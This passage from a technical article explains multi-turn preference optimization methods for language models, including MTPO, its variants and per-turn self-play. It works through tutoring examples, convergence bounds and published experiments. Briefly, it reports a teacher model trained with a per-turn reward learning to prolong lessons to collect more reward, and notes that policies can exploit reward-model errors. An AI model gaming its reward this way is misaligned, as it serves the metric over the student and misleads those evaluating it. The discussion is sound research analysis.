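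The penalty in the Q-function covers the current turn and all later ones. The current turn's penalty is the same for every response at a given history, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Later penalties do affect it, because they lower the value of responses that lead to histories where the policy differs greatly from the reference.

Because the opponent starts from the opening prompt, MTPO can use a single opposing conversation for every turn, whereas REFUEL has to return to a chosen history and play the conversation to the end again. However, MTPO doesn't get two continuations of the same history whose results it can subtract, so it needs a critic to estimate what each response contributed.

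### Dividing the game into separate updates

A policy specifies what to do at every possible history, so searching over complete policies is hopeless. Lang and colleagues avoid this with a value-difference lemma, which breaks the difference between two policies into contributions from individual histories. For an old policy π, a new policy π' and a fixed opponent π̄, it states that

P_α(π' ≻ π̄) − P_α(π ≻ π̄) = E_{π'} [ Σ_h ( Σ_y [π'(y | x_h) − π(y | x_h)] Q_α^{π,π̄}(x_h, y) − α KL(π' ‖ μ)[x_h] + α KL(π ‖ μ)[x_h] ) ].

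The inner sum measures how much the new policy shifts probability towards responses with higher Q-values. The last two terms account for the change in the penalty. The average is over the histories the new policy reaches, but the Q-values are those of the old policy.

The tutor with three styles shows how this works if we ignore the penalty and use the old policy as the opponent. The old policy opens with the worked example 40% of the time and then chooses equally between a lecture and a quiz. The worked example has a Q-value of 0.53, the average of those two styles' win rates against the old policy (0.50 and 0.56). Asking for an opinion has a Q-value of 0.48, which is how often a discussion beats the old policy.

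Suppose the new policy opens with the worked example 60% of the time and follows it with a quiz 75% of the time. The change at the opening contributes 0.2 × (0.53 − 0.48) = 0.010. The change after the worked example contributes 0.25 × (0.56 − 0.50) = 0.015, but only in the 60% of conversations that get there, which makes 0.009. According to the lemma, the new policy should therefore beat the old one 51.9% of the time. To check this directly, the new policy gives lectures in 15% of conversations, quizzes in 45% and discussions in 40%, so its win rate is

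0.15 × 50% + 0.45 × 56% + 0.40 × 48% = 51.9%.

An algorithm can therefore improve the response probabilities at each history separately, using the old policy's Q-values. If every change is an improvement after accounting for the penalty, the whole policy does better against that opponent.

However, the lemma assumes a fixed opponent, and in self-play the opponent changes along with the policy. Beating the previous policy 51.9% of the time doesn't show that the new one is closer to the equilibrium. The tutor that went from lectures to discussions to quizzes and back also beat its previous version at each step.

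### The update

In round t, MTPO chooses the response probabilities at each history that maximise

η_t Σ_y π(y | x_h) Q_α^{π_t,π_t}(x_h, y) − αη_t KL(π ‖ μ)[x_h] − (1 − αη_t) KL(π ‖ π_t)[x_h].

Both policies in the Q-function are the current one, π_t. The two penalties keep the new policy close to the reference policy and to the current policy, and their weights add up to 1. The exact solution is

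π_{t+1}(y | x_h) ∝ μ(y | x_h)^{αη_t} · π_t(y | x_h)^{1−αη_t} · exp( η_t Q_α^{π_t,π_t}(x_h, y) ).

Lang and colleagues set the learning rate to η_t = 2 / (α(t + 2)). With rounds counted from t = 0, αη_t is 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The first round therefore uses the current policy only as an opponent, and later rounds keep the new policy increasingly close to the current one.

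In the example of the three tutoring styles, each style counts as one response, the shares start equal, and α = 0.1. In the first round, lectures have a win rate 0.1 higher than either of the other styles. With a learning rate of 10, this difference multiplies the share of lectures by e, or about 2.7, relative to the others. Lectures then make up 58% of conversations, and quizzes and discussions make up 21% each.

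In the second round, discussions benefit because they beat lectures, which are now common. A lecture still wins 54% of the time and a discussion 52%, but a quiz wins only 37%.

| Updates completed | Lecture | Quiz | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| 3 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 4 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Equilibrium | 44% | 20% | 37% |

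The shares overshoot and then settle. The policy stops changing when

π*(y | x_h) ∝ μ(y | x_h) · exp( Q_α^{π*,π*}(x_h, y) / α ),

which has the form of the exact RLHF solution, with a Q-value based on win rates in place of the score. At the equilibrium, for example, a lecture's win rate is 1.8 points higher than a discussion's. Dividing 0.018 by α and exponentiating gives about 1.19, which is the ratio of their shares.

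Under this formula, the policy also can't learn any response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. For example, if the reference policy never asks clarifying questions, MTPO can't introduce them.

With several turns, each round updates the policy at all histories at once, and improvements late in a conversation raise the value of earlier responses. In the example where the judge looks only at the student's final sum, suppose the reference policy uses the two openings equally, and also the two responses to a confused student. After the first round, the tutor draws the bars for 88% of confused students and opens with its question 73% of the time. The opening's update used the old success rate of 40% with confused students. That rate is now 55%, so the next round gives the question more credit. Its advantage over stating the rule grows from 0.10 to about 0.11, even after a small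 penalty for straying from the reference at the second turn, and labels collected before training would not reflect this gain.

### Why the policy converges

Let K_t be the distance from the equilibrium policy π* to the current policy, KL_p(π* ‖ π_t). The proof bounds the distance after the next update by three terms:

K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αη_t) K_t + 8H η_t² Q_max² + η_t [ P_α(π_t ≻ π_t) − P_α(π* ≻ π_t) ].

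The first term is smaller than the old distance because of the pull towards the reference policy. The second is the error from taking a finite step, where Q_max bounds the size of the Q-function. The third comes from using the value-difference lemma to add up the changes at individual histories. A policy scores one half against itself, and the equilibrium policy scores at least one half against any opponent, so the bracket is never positive and we can drop it.

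With the learning rate above, the step-size error shrinks fast enough to give

KL_p(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ 32 H Q_max² / (α² (t + 1)).

The bound applies to the latest policy rather than to an average. Without the penalty (α = 0), the first term would not shrink the distance, so this argument would fail.

For ten turns, α = 0.1 and Q_max = 1, its most favourable value, the bound is 32,000/(t + 1). The equilibrium policy must score at least one half against the reference policy after its penalty is subtracted. Its win rate can't exceed 1, so its penalty is at most one half and its divergence from the reference is at most 1/(2α) = 5. Training starts at the reference policy, so this limit of 5 holds before any training, and the bound doesn't fall below it until about round 6,400.

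For the three tutoring styles, the theorem's upper bound on the divergence after ten rounds is about 290, while the actual divergence is about 0.0006. The example is far simpler than a real conversation, but the theorem is a poor guide to how long training takes.

Q_max is also much larger for a language model. The proof bounds Q_max using the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any response. Suppose each response has 100 tokens, and each token in the least likely response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With the same H and α, the bound in the paper's appendix becomes about 15 billion/(t + 1).

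The theorem also requires exact Q-values and a separate update at every possible history. It shows that self-play can reach the equilibrium without averaging, but not whether a particular training run has done so.

### The same algorithm with a reward model

If the opponent is held fixed for one round, each finished conversation has an ordinary reward, namely its chance of beating that opponent. The update doesn't depend on where this reward comes from. Lang and colleagues therefore also define multi-turn RLHF, in which a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the final state:

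Q_α^{π,RLHF}(x_h, y_h) = E_π [ r(x_{H+1}) − α Σ_{h'=h}^{H} KL(π ‖ μ)[x_{h'}] | x_h, y_h ].

The rest of the algorithm stays the same, and the proof gives the same bound on the distance to the best policy under that reward and penalty. The important difference is that in MTPO, as in SPO, a conversation's reward falls as the opponent improves. For example, a successful tutoring conversation wins 67.5% of the time against a tutor with a 65% success rate, but only 55% of the time against one with a 90% success rate.

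This makes multi-turn RLHF a useful baseline. If MTPO outperformed only single-response training, the gain might come entirely from judging complete conversations, not from the game. Comparing MTPO with multi-turn RLHF separates the two effects, although the reward model and the preference model may still differ in quality.

### MTPO-τ

MTPO-τ is a variant that carries over Nash-MD's mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. At each history the mixture, π_t^α, gives the reference policy a weight of αη_t, and the update is

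π_{t+1}(y | x_h) ∝ π_t^α(y | x_h) · exp( η_t Q_α^{π_t^α,π_t^α}(x_h, y) ).

The paper's main text, last revised in December 2024, is inconsistent about the Q-function. In one place, the current policy π_t continues the conversation and only the opponent uses the mixture. The displayed update and the proof in the appendix use the mixture for both, so the convergence theorem for MTPO-τ applies to that version.

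Substituting the mixture's definition into the update gives it the same form as MTPO's update, but with a different Q-function. Lang and colleagues conclude that Nash-MD is also a self-play algorithm, in which the mixture plays against itself. For a single turn, MTPO-τ and Nash-MD are identical.

In the tutoring example, the first round gives the same result as MTPO because the current and reference policies are identical. In the second round, the opponent lectures 41% of the time instead of 58%, so discussions gain less from beating lectures. The new shares are 57% lectures, 18% quizzes and 25% discussions, compared with 55%, 12% and 33% for MTPO.

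The bound for MTPO-τ has the same form, with a constant of 8 for the policy π_t and 9 for the mixture, instead of 32. These bounds are too loose for the smaller constants to suggest faster training. Lang and colleagues suggest a more practical advantage. During training, π_t may become nearly deterministic, and two conversations sampled from it may then be too similar to compare informatively. The mixture is more random, so its conversations differ more.

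Generating text from the mixture also requires running both the current model and the reference model. Developers can't calculate the mixture exactly over all possible responses, so Munos and colleagues approximate it by interpolating between the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each token. In their experiments with MTPO-τ, Lang and colleagues set the reference policy's share, τ, to 0.0375. In the theory, the share instead starts at 1 and falls each round, reaching 0.0375 after about 51 rounds.

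### The neural version

A language model can't store a separate set of probabilities for every history. The version that Lang and colleagues tested therefore uses an actor-critic method. Before training starts, they fit a preference model to pairs of finished conversations, and then repeat these steps:

1. The current policy holds two conversations from the same opening prompt, with another language model as the user.
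2. The preference model gives the probability p that the first conversation is better. The first then has a final result of p, and the second has 1 − p.
3. The critic predicts the result at each turn, and the algorithm uses these predictions to estimate how much each response contributed.
4. The policy makes responses with a positive contribution more likely, subject to the penalty for straying from the reference policy.

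A single sampled conversation represents the opponent's whole range of behaviour. A good conversation may happen to be compared with an even better one, so the final result is noisy and the critic has to average over many pairs.

To estimate a response's contribution, Lang and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that combines the critic's predictions with the final result. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the opening and 0.4 after the student's first reply, and the finished conversation gets 0.8. If we trust the critic completely, the opening response contributed 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If we use only the final result, it contributed 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. The method has a parameter λ that sets the balance between the two. At the value used in the experiments, 0.95, the opening gets

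(0.4 − 0.5) + 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.4) = +0.28,

leaving out the KL penalty and any discount for later turns. The tutor's second response gets 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4.

With an estimated contribution of Â, the policy's loss for response y_h at history x_h is

−Â log π(y_h | x_h) + α KL(π ‖ μ)[x_h].

The critic makes one prediction per turn, whereas RLHF implementations often make one per token. Predicting once per turn matches the theory, which treats a whole response as a single action, but it gives every token in a response the same credit. If a tutor explains something well and then adds a false statement, the update doesn't distinguish between the two parts.

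This loss also omits the penalty for moving away from the current policy, the (1 − αη_t) KL(π ‖ π_t) term in MTPO's update. Lang and colleagues drop it for simplicity and to save computation, as the practical version of Nash-MD does. They argue that the penalty for straying from μ already provides stability, but expect that restoring the missing term would improve the results. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

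The three tutoring styles show why the term can matter. Without it, the exact solution in each round is μ(y) · exp(Q/α), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the tutor's policy changes as follows.

| Updates completed | Lecture | Quiz | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
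| 4 | 33% | 34% | 32% |
| 5 | 59% | 21% | 20% |

After four updates, the policy is almost back where it started, and the cycle repeats. The reference penalty alone doesn't stop it. The neural version probably behaves better, since each policy-gradient step changes the model only slightly, which has some of the effect of the missing term. But whether the steps are small enough depends on the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and the MTPO theorem doesn't establish whether they are.

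Later work partly fills this gap. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy produced by a simple form of self-play policy gradient can converge with high probability, for general ways of representing policies. However, the proof may need a strong penalty because the best response changes with the opponent. The paper removes this condition by dividing training into a series of easier games, each with extra regularisation. This supports the view of Lang and colleagues that additional stabilisation would help. The theorem concerns games like the one Nash-MD solves, so applying it to conversations would probably need a further argument.

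The condition on the penalty is a concern for the MTPO experiments. Lang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0025 to 0.1 and chose ones no greater than 0.01, where the pull towards the reference is weak. They trained for 50,000 steps. For ten-turn conversations and α = 0.01, even the favourable version of the MTPO bound would improve on what we know at the start only after about 64,000 exact rounds, so the evidence that the neural version works has to come from its results.

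Other papers propose faster algorithms. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that the last policy can approach the equilibrium at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, though again only when the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the number of updates needed, but it changes the game so that the judge compares the two conversations at every turn.

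## Experimental results for Multi-turn Preference Optimization

Shani and colleagues, who developed MTPO, tested its neural version in two simulated settings. One is a school lesson, where the only feedback is a judge's comparison of two lessons. The other is a car sale, where each conversation gets a score based on the price.

### A simulated classroom

Shani and colleagues built the first setting, Education Dialogue, for this experiment and released its data. A teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War to a student, without knowing at the start whether the student likes discussions, lectures, hands-on activities, or stories and games. Some students become rude or anxious when the lesson doesn't suit them, while others adapt or tell the teacher what they would prefer.

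Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote complete conversations from descriptions like these. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on the conversations, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. Both came from T5, a language model family older than ChatGPT, in versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

To collect preferences, they sampled pairs of lessons from the two small models and had Gemini pick the better one. They instructed it to favour teachers who explain things clearly and enthusiastically and encourage questions, and students who feel comfortable asking for clarification or challenging an idea. They used its choices to train both a reward model for multi-turn RLHF and a preference model for MTPO. Each training run would take about six days at the typical speed given in the paper.

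The supervised fine-tuned teacher, which only imitates Gemini's conversations, is a weak baseline. The researchers had told Gemini that the teacher should have only a small chance of success, and that some teachers should blame the student or give up. In one sample lesson from the fine-tuned models, the teacher calls class discussions a waste of time and tells an overwhelmed student that it's the student's fault. Almost any training towards Gemini's criteria should improve on this baseline, so comparisons between teachers trained this way are more informative.

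### Two kinds of single-turn labels

For the single-turn baselines, Shani and colleagues sampled two possible teacher responses at each turn and labelled the better one in two ways:

- **Predicted labels.** Gemini read the conversation so far and the two responses, and predicted which would lead to the better interaction.
- **Played-out labels.** The teacher and student models continued the conversation from each response to the end, and Gemini compared the two complete lessons.

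They trained one teacher with RLHF and one with Nash-MD on each set of labels, which gives four single-turn baselines.

Both kinds of label take later turns into account, so the baselines are stronger than ordinary single-turn training. The played-out labels resemble those that Zhang and colleagues used for clarifying questions, and they can become outdated as training changes the teacher. No baseline uses labels that ignore later turns, so the experiment can't show how much ignoring them would hurt performance.

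### Win rates in the classroom

Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, judged the main comparison. Shani and colleagues had checked that its judgments correlated with Gemini's. They trained each method three times and compared every run of one method with every run of the other, using 1,600 conversations. The table shows each multi-turn method's win rate as a percentage.

| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
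|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Single-turn RLHF, predicted labels | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Single-turn RLHF, played-out labels | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Single-turn Nash-MD, predicted labels | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Single-turn Nash-MD, played-out labels | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | – | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| MTPO | 43.3 | – | 56.1 |

All three multi-turn methods beat all four single-turn baselines, but some of the margins are uncertain. MTPO-τ led multi-turn RLHF by 8.8 points, and its win rate had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across pairs of runs, so the lead is fairly reliable. Plain MTPO led by 6.7 points with a standard deviation of 5.3, and with only three runs of each method, that lead could be due to chance. Multi-turn RLHF's results against the single-turn baselines varied by 5 to 8 points.

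Shani and colleagues then had Gemini Ultra judge the most promising methods on 1,000 conversations per comparison. The single-turn RLHF model in this table used predicted labels.

| Comparison (win rate of the first method, %) | Flan-T5 XL as judge | Gemini as judge, 770M models | Gemini as judge, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 60.1 | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 58.8 | 71.2 | 86.1 |
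| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 64.6 | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| MTPO-τ against supervised fine-tuning | 90.7 | 91.4 | 95.9 |

The paper reports a 95.1% win rate for MTPO-τ but lists the reverse comparison as 6.9%, which implies a win rate of 93.1%. One of the two entries must be wrong, though MTPO-τ's lead is large in either case.

Both judges rank the methods in the same order. The gaps are much wider for the 3B models, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The results with Gemini as judge include no measure of variation between training runs. For the 770M models, multi-turn RLHF's 4.8-point lead over single-turn RLHF with Gemini as judge is smaller than the variation in the same comparison with Flan-T5 as judge.

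### Why the single-turn Nash method did worse

Among the single-turn baselines, RLHF beat Nash-MD 62.8% of the time with predicted labels and 56.8% with played-out labels. The standard deviations were below 2 points, so this is one of the clearer results. It is also surprising, because most versions of Nash-MD slightly outperformed RLHF in Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment.

Shani and colleagues suggest that the single-turn preference models were very inaccurate, because it is hard to tell from one response how a lesson will go. Nash-MD then found an equilibrium for an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy and so did less damage.

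That explanation is plausible but untested. It implies that the Nash-MD teachers moved further from the reference policy, but the paper doesn't report how far the teachers moved. The Nash-MD teachers beat the supervised teacher only 65.3% and 67.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 80.3% for single-turn RLHF. They may have moved far from the reference policy in a bad direction, or they may have learned less.

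Poor foresight by the judge also can't explain the result with played-out labels, because Gemini saw both complete lessons. Random events later in each lesson could still have made those labels noisy, and they would have gone out of date during training. Shani and colleagues mention this second problem for single-turn methods in general, but it would affect RLHF too.

### Selling cars

The second setting, Car Dealer, comes from LMRL-Gym, a benchmark for training language models on multi-turn tasks. The model plays a dealer who tries to sell a car to a simulated customer at the highest possible price. Shani and colleagues fine-tuned 770M T5 models on the benchmark's published conversations to play the dealer and the customer. When a conversation ended in a sale, a Flan-T5 model extracted the price, which served as the reward.

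This setting has a true score, so the researchers could generate comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, an oracle supplied the correct feedback during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning received the price, while MTPO received only the Bradley-Terry probability that one conversation beats the other. In the second, the researchers used the oracle to label comparisons beforehand and trained a reward model and a preference model on them. Multi-turn RLHF then learned from the reward model and MTPO from the preference model.

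The table gives the average reward over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of feedback | Training on rewards | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 58.4 ± 0.3 | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Models learned from comparisons | 53.2 ± 0.3 | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that MTPO learns as well as ordinary reinforcement learning despite receiving weaker information. With the oracle, MTPO did only about 2% worse, though the intervals don't overlap.

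With learned models, MTPO's average reward was 10% higher than RLHF's. MTPO also scored 1.5 points higher with a learned preference model than with the oracle that had labelled that model's training data. A learned model can't contain more accurate information about prices than the oracle, so something else must explain the gain, such as smoother feedback or better-suited training settings. The same factor may also have contributed to MTPO's lead over RLHF.

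### Conversation-level feedback and the equilibrium

Multi-turn RLHF is the halfway step between single-turn RLHF and MTPO, with conversation-level feedback but no equilibrium.

In the classroom task, with Flan-T5 as judge, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 60.1% of the time and MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF 58.8% of the time, so the two steps brought similar gains. With Gemini as judge and 770M models, the second step brought a much larger gain than the first (71.2% against 54.8%). With 3B models, both gains were large. The experiments therefore support both changes but don't give a stable estimate of their relative importance.

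Moving from maximising a reward to finding an equilibrium helped when the judge compared whole lessons but hurt when it compared single responses. When feedback is poor, finding an equilibrium may produce a worse policy than maximising an equally poor reward.

The classroom results show no circular preferences among the eight methods, which can be ranked so that each beats all those below it, with MTPO-τ first and supervised fine-tuning last. This is weak evidence that the judge's preferences are free of cycles, because each figure averages over many lessons, which could hide cycles among individual lessons.

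The win rates do not fit a single Bradley-Terry scale. Single-turn RLHF with predicted labels beats supervised fine-tuning 83.6% of the time, and multi-turn RLHF beats single-turn RLHF 60.1% of the time. On a single scale, these rates would imply that multi-turn RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning about 88% of the time, but the measured rate is 78.8%.

A judge that scores lessons consistently could still produce this pattern if lesson quality varies more under some methods than others. For example, every supervised lesson might score 1 and every single-turn RLHF lesson 2, while multi-turn RLHF lessons score 3 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. A judge that always picks the higher score would then prefer multi-turn RLHF to each of the other two methods 60% of the time, and single-turn RLHF to supervised fine-tuning every time.

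Car Dealer is the better test because its true preferences can't be circular. MTPO still beat RLHF there when both used learned models, so handling circular preferences can't explain that gain.

One possible explanation is that MTPO compares current outputs with each other. As the dealer improves, its conversations become less like those in the original data, and a reward model must score each one separately. A preference model only has to compare two conversations from the current dealer and pick the better sale. Shani and colleagues likewise suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model, perhaps because it depends less on the policy that produced the data.

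With exact feedback from the oracle, MTPO did slightly worse than training on the price, even though it still compared current outputs with each other. Self-play therefore had an advantage only with learned models, whose errors a policy can exploit. A reward model may give a misjudged conversation an extremely high score, but a preference model's estimated chance of winning can't exceed 100%.

This leaves two explanations for MTPO's lead. The preference model may have been more accurate than the reward model, or comparing current outputs may have made errors less harmful. Researchers could test this by running MTPO with the reward model as judge, using σ(r − r') for each pair of conversations. If MTPO kept its lead, the comparisons between current outputs would explain it, and if not, the preference model would. The multiplayer Nash method described earlier improved on its baselines with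 a reward model as judge, which suggests that the comparisons can help by themselves, at least for single responses.

Tuning may also have affected the results. The preference-based methods had one more setting to tune than RLHF, the reference policy's share in the mixture. The three multi-turn methods also ended up with different penalties for deviating from the reference policy, so differences in their win rates may partly reflect the penalties rather than the algorithms.

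### What the classroom win rates leave out

Gemini's instructions asked for qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic" and did not mention factual accuracy or the student's preferred way of learning. In one published lesson, the teacher lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War, and the student later claims to understand the topic.

No people took part as students or judges. Shani and colleagues argue that human evaluation would be irrelevant because the goal was to match Gemini's preferences. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it means the win rates don't measure teaching ability.

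Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a more specific reason for caution in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They reused Education Dialogue, with the small Google model Gemma 2B simulating the students, and limited the students to two learning styles. The baseline teacher, trained by multi-turn RLHF with a reward based on the original judging instructions, seldom tried to find out how the student liked to learn. A classifier could guess the student's style better than chance, mainly because some students mentioned it unprompted.

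Wan and colleagues added a reward at each turn for learning about the student. After every reply, a larger Gemma model estimates the probability of each learning style, and the teacher is rewarded when the estimate for the true style rises. If the teacher asks how the student likes to learn and that estimate rises from 50% to 80%, the teacher earns 0.3 times a fixed weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting teachers with the baseline on two criteria.

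| Extra reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of the true style | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Rise in its logarithm | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, at every turn | 63.0% | 40.5% |

The first teacher adapted to students far better than the baseline but lost to it on the original criteria. The third teacher also learned to prolong the lesson, because every extra turn brought more reward.

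According to Wan and colleagues, optimising the original reward makes personalisation worse, because the reward does not depend on which student the teacher has. In some lessons the baseline teacher insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. MTPO's judge worked from the same instructions, so its teachers could have won without learning to adapt to the student, and nobody appears to have checked whether they learned to.

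The later paper *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using tasks with known numerical answers. A tutor guides a simulated student towards the solution, and researchers can check the result without asking a judge which lesson was better, although the student is still a language model.

### Replications and newer models

There appears to be no published replication of the MTPO results and no test of the algorithm on a current model. The closest follow-up, by Wan and colleagues, used multi-turn RLHF instead of MTPO and shares a co-author, Lior Shani, with the MTPO paper. Shani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and leave larger models and more realistic settings to future research.

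*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) applies Direct Nash Optimization, another equilibrium-based method, to single responses. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and an older Mistral 7B model's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Equilibrium methods can therefore improve models larger than T5, but the experiments did not test them on whole conversations.

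Results in *S-SPPO* (2026) suggest that such gains may not carry over to later turns. The paper tests SPPO, a self-play method for single responses that is distinct from Swamy and colleagues' SPO. Over three rounds of SPPO, Llama 3 8B's first-turn score on MT-Bench rose from 8.29 to 8.36 out of 10, while its second-turn score fell from 7.73 to 7.49. These changes are small, but they are consistent with the classroom experiment, in which Nash-MD trained on single responses did poorly over whole lessons.

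Work on multi-turn data for newer models has mostly used simpler methods. Graf and colleagues, for example, built preference pairs by treating a strong model's response as better than a weak model's. Their experiments with Olmo 3 7B therefore don't show whether a game between complete conversations would improve such a model.

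## Self-play with a comparison at every turn

MTPO gets one verdict on each pair of conversations and needs a critic to divide it among the turns. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu and colleagues instead have the judge compare the two conversations after every turn. Two copies of the model still start separate conversations from the same prompt, but the aim is now to win as many of the H comparisons as possible.

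### Adding up the win rates

At turn h, one copy gives response y_h to history x_h, and the other gives y'_h to x'_h. The judge reads both conversations up to these responses, before either user replies. The training goal is

max over π, min over π' of E[ Σ_h P((x_h, y_h) ≻ (x'_h, y'_h)) ].

The two players' totals add up to H, so an equilibrium policy averages at least H/2 wins against any opponent. Unlike MTPO's game, this one has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is only the starting point.

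The pairwise value function is the number of comparisons a player can expect to win from turn h to the end:

V_h^{π,π'}(x_h, x'_h) = E[ Σ_{k=h}^{H} P((x_k, y_k) ≻ (x'_k, y'_k)) | x_h, x'_h ].

The matching Q-function adds the current comparison to the value of what follows:

Q_h^{π,π'}(x_h, y_h, x'_h, y'_h) = P((x_h, y_h) ≻ (x'_h, y'_h)) + E[ V_{h+1}^{π,π'}(x_{h+1}, x'_{h+1}) ].

Both functions depend on two conversations, but each copy of the model sees only its own, so the game is partially observed. Most research on games with several steps assumes that both players see everything, as in chess. If the automated tutor could see the other lesson, it could give a quiz whenever the other tutor led a discussion, and a discussion whenever the other tutor lectured. That skill would be useless after training, when there is no other lesson to counter. The tutor therefore has to choose its response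 from its own history, and the value of that response is an average over the conversations the opponent might be having.

### For and against judging every turn

The main argument for more frequent feedback is that it makes credit assignment easier. Wu and colleagues give the example of two solutions to a maths problem that reach the same correct answer, though one has an error in its second step. A judge has no reason to prefer either solution from the answers alone, but can pick the one without the error by also comparing them after the second step.

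In a chat, the user may ask three unrelated questions, so a verdict on the whole conversation is weak evidence about the first answer. Suppose one first answer beats another 80% of the time when the two are compared alone, but the judge bases its overall verdict on one of the three turns, picked at random, and the answers in the other two turns are evenly matched. The conversation with the better first answer then wins only 60% of the time. Telling the two first answers apart takes about 100 comparisons of whole conversations, but only about a dozen of the first answers alone. Judging each turn also takes less compute, because the judge reads less text.

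The judge rereads the opening at every turn, so a good first response can help win all H comparisons. Wu and colleagues welcome this, arguing that people master simple, early tasks before harder ones. This argument is less convincing because adding up the win rates changes which policy is best, not just how quickly the model learns it.

A comparison at every turn can train the meeting assistant not to ask clarifying questions, even when judges prefer the complete conversations in which it asks. With the strong model, a conversation that starts with a clarifying question wins 54.2% of comparisons between complete conversations. Suppose the conversations have two turns, and that after the first response the judge prefers the direct action 70% of the time because it looks finished. Asking then wins an average of 0.3 + 0.542 = 0.842 comparisons over the two turns, and acting directly wins 1.158,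 so the equilibrium policy never asks. Asking is worthwhile in this game only if the judge prefers the question at least 45.8% of the time before seeing the reply.

A critic also gives feedback at every turn, but it estimates progress towards the final result, so the goal stays the same. Per-turn verdicts are safe only if the judge's verdict on an unfinished conversation agrees well enough with how the conversation turns out. Wu and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the task, and when the ending matters most, they recommend using the final verdict or averaging it with the per-turn verdicts.

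### MPO

Their first algorithm is Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO). Like MTPO, it uses a value-difference lemma to improve the response probabilities at each history separately:

π_{t+1}(y | x_h) ∝ π_t(y | x_h) · exp( η E[ Q_h^{π_t,π_t}(x_h, y, x'_h, y'_h) ] ).

The average is over the histories and responses the opponent might have reached by the same turn. The method does not pull the policy towards a fixed reference, so the policy can circle around the equilibrium, as the SPO tutor did. The convergence theorem therefore applies to the average of the policies from all rounds.

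For a language model, the practical version turns this update into a regression, much as REFUEL does. It minimises

( ln [π(y_h | x_h) / π_t(y_h | x_h)] − η( Q̂ − (H − h + 1)/2 ) )²,

where Q̂ is an estimate of the expected number of wins from turn h onwards. The term (H − h + 1)/2 replaces the normalising constant. It is the number of wins a player would expect if every remaining comparison were even. With one comparison left and η = 1, a response that wins 70% of the time has a target of 0.2, which would make it about 22% more likely. A response that wins half the time stays as it is.

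To estimate Q̂, the current policy holds a conversation and then generates several more responses to each history in it, which the judge compares with one another. This differs greatly from the theory, in which the opponent's conversation starts again from the opening prompt. Practical MPO therefore leaves out opponent conversations that never reach the same history, such as the discussions that made a quiz the better choice after the tutor's worked example.

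### From response probabilities to frequencies

The second algorithm, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), works with occupancy measures, the frequencies that DMPO also uses. The occupancy measure d_h^π(x, y) is how often policy π reaches history x at turn h and gives response y. If the tutor opens with its question in half of its conversations, and 30% of those students are confused, it meets a student confused by that question in 15% of all conversations. If it draws two bars for half of these students, that history and response occur together in 7.5% of all conversations. Dividing 7.5% by 15% recovers the policy's 50% probability of drawing the bars.

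Given the opening prompt, the two conversations are independent, so the chance of any pair of situations is the product of their frequencies. The expected number of wins is therefore

V^{π,π'} = Σ_h Σ d_h^π(x, y) · P((x, y) ≻ (x', y')) · d_h^{π'}(x', y'),

where the inner sum covers all histories and responses of both players.

This expression is linear in each player's frequencies but not in the response probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late history is a product of the probabilities of all the earlier responses. Using frequencies gives a long conversation the same mathematical form as the choice among lectures, quizzes and discussions, except that some policy must be able to produce the frequencies. DMPO's ideal measure may not meet this condition. Each set of frequencies also describes a single conversation, so the resulting policy doesn't need the opponent's conversation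 as input.

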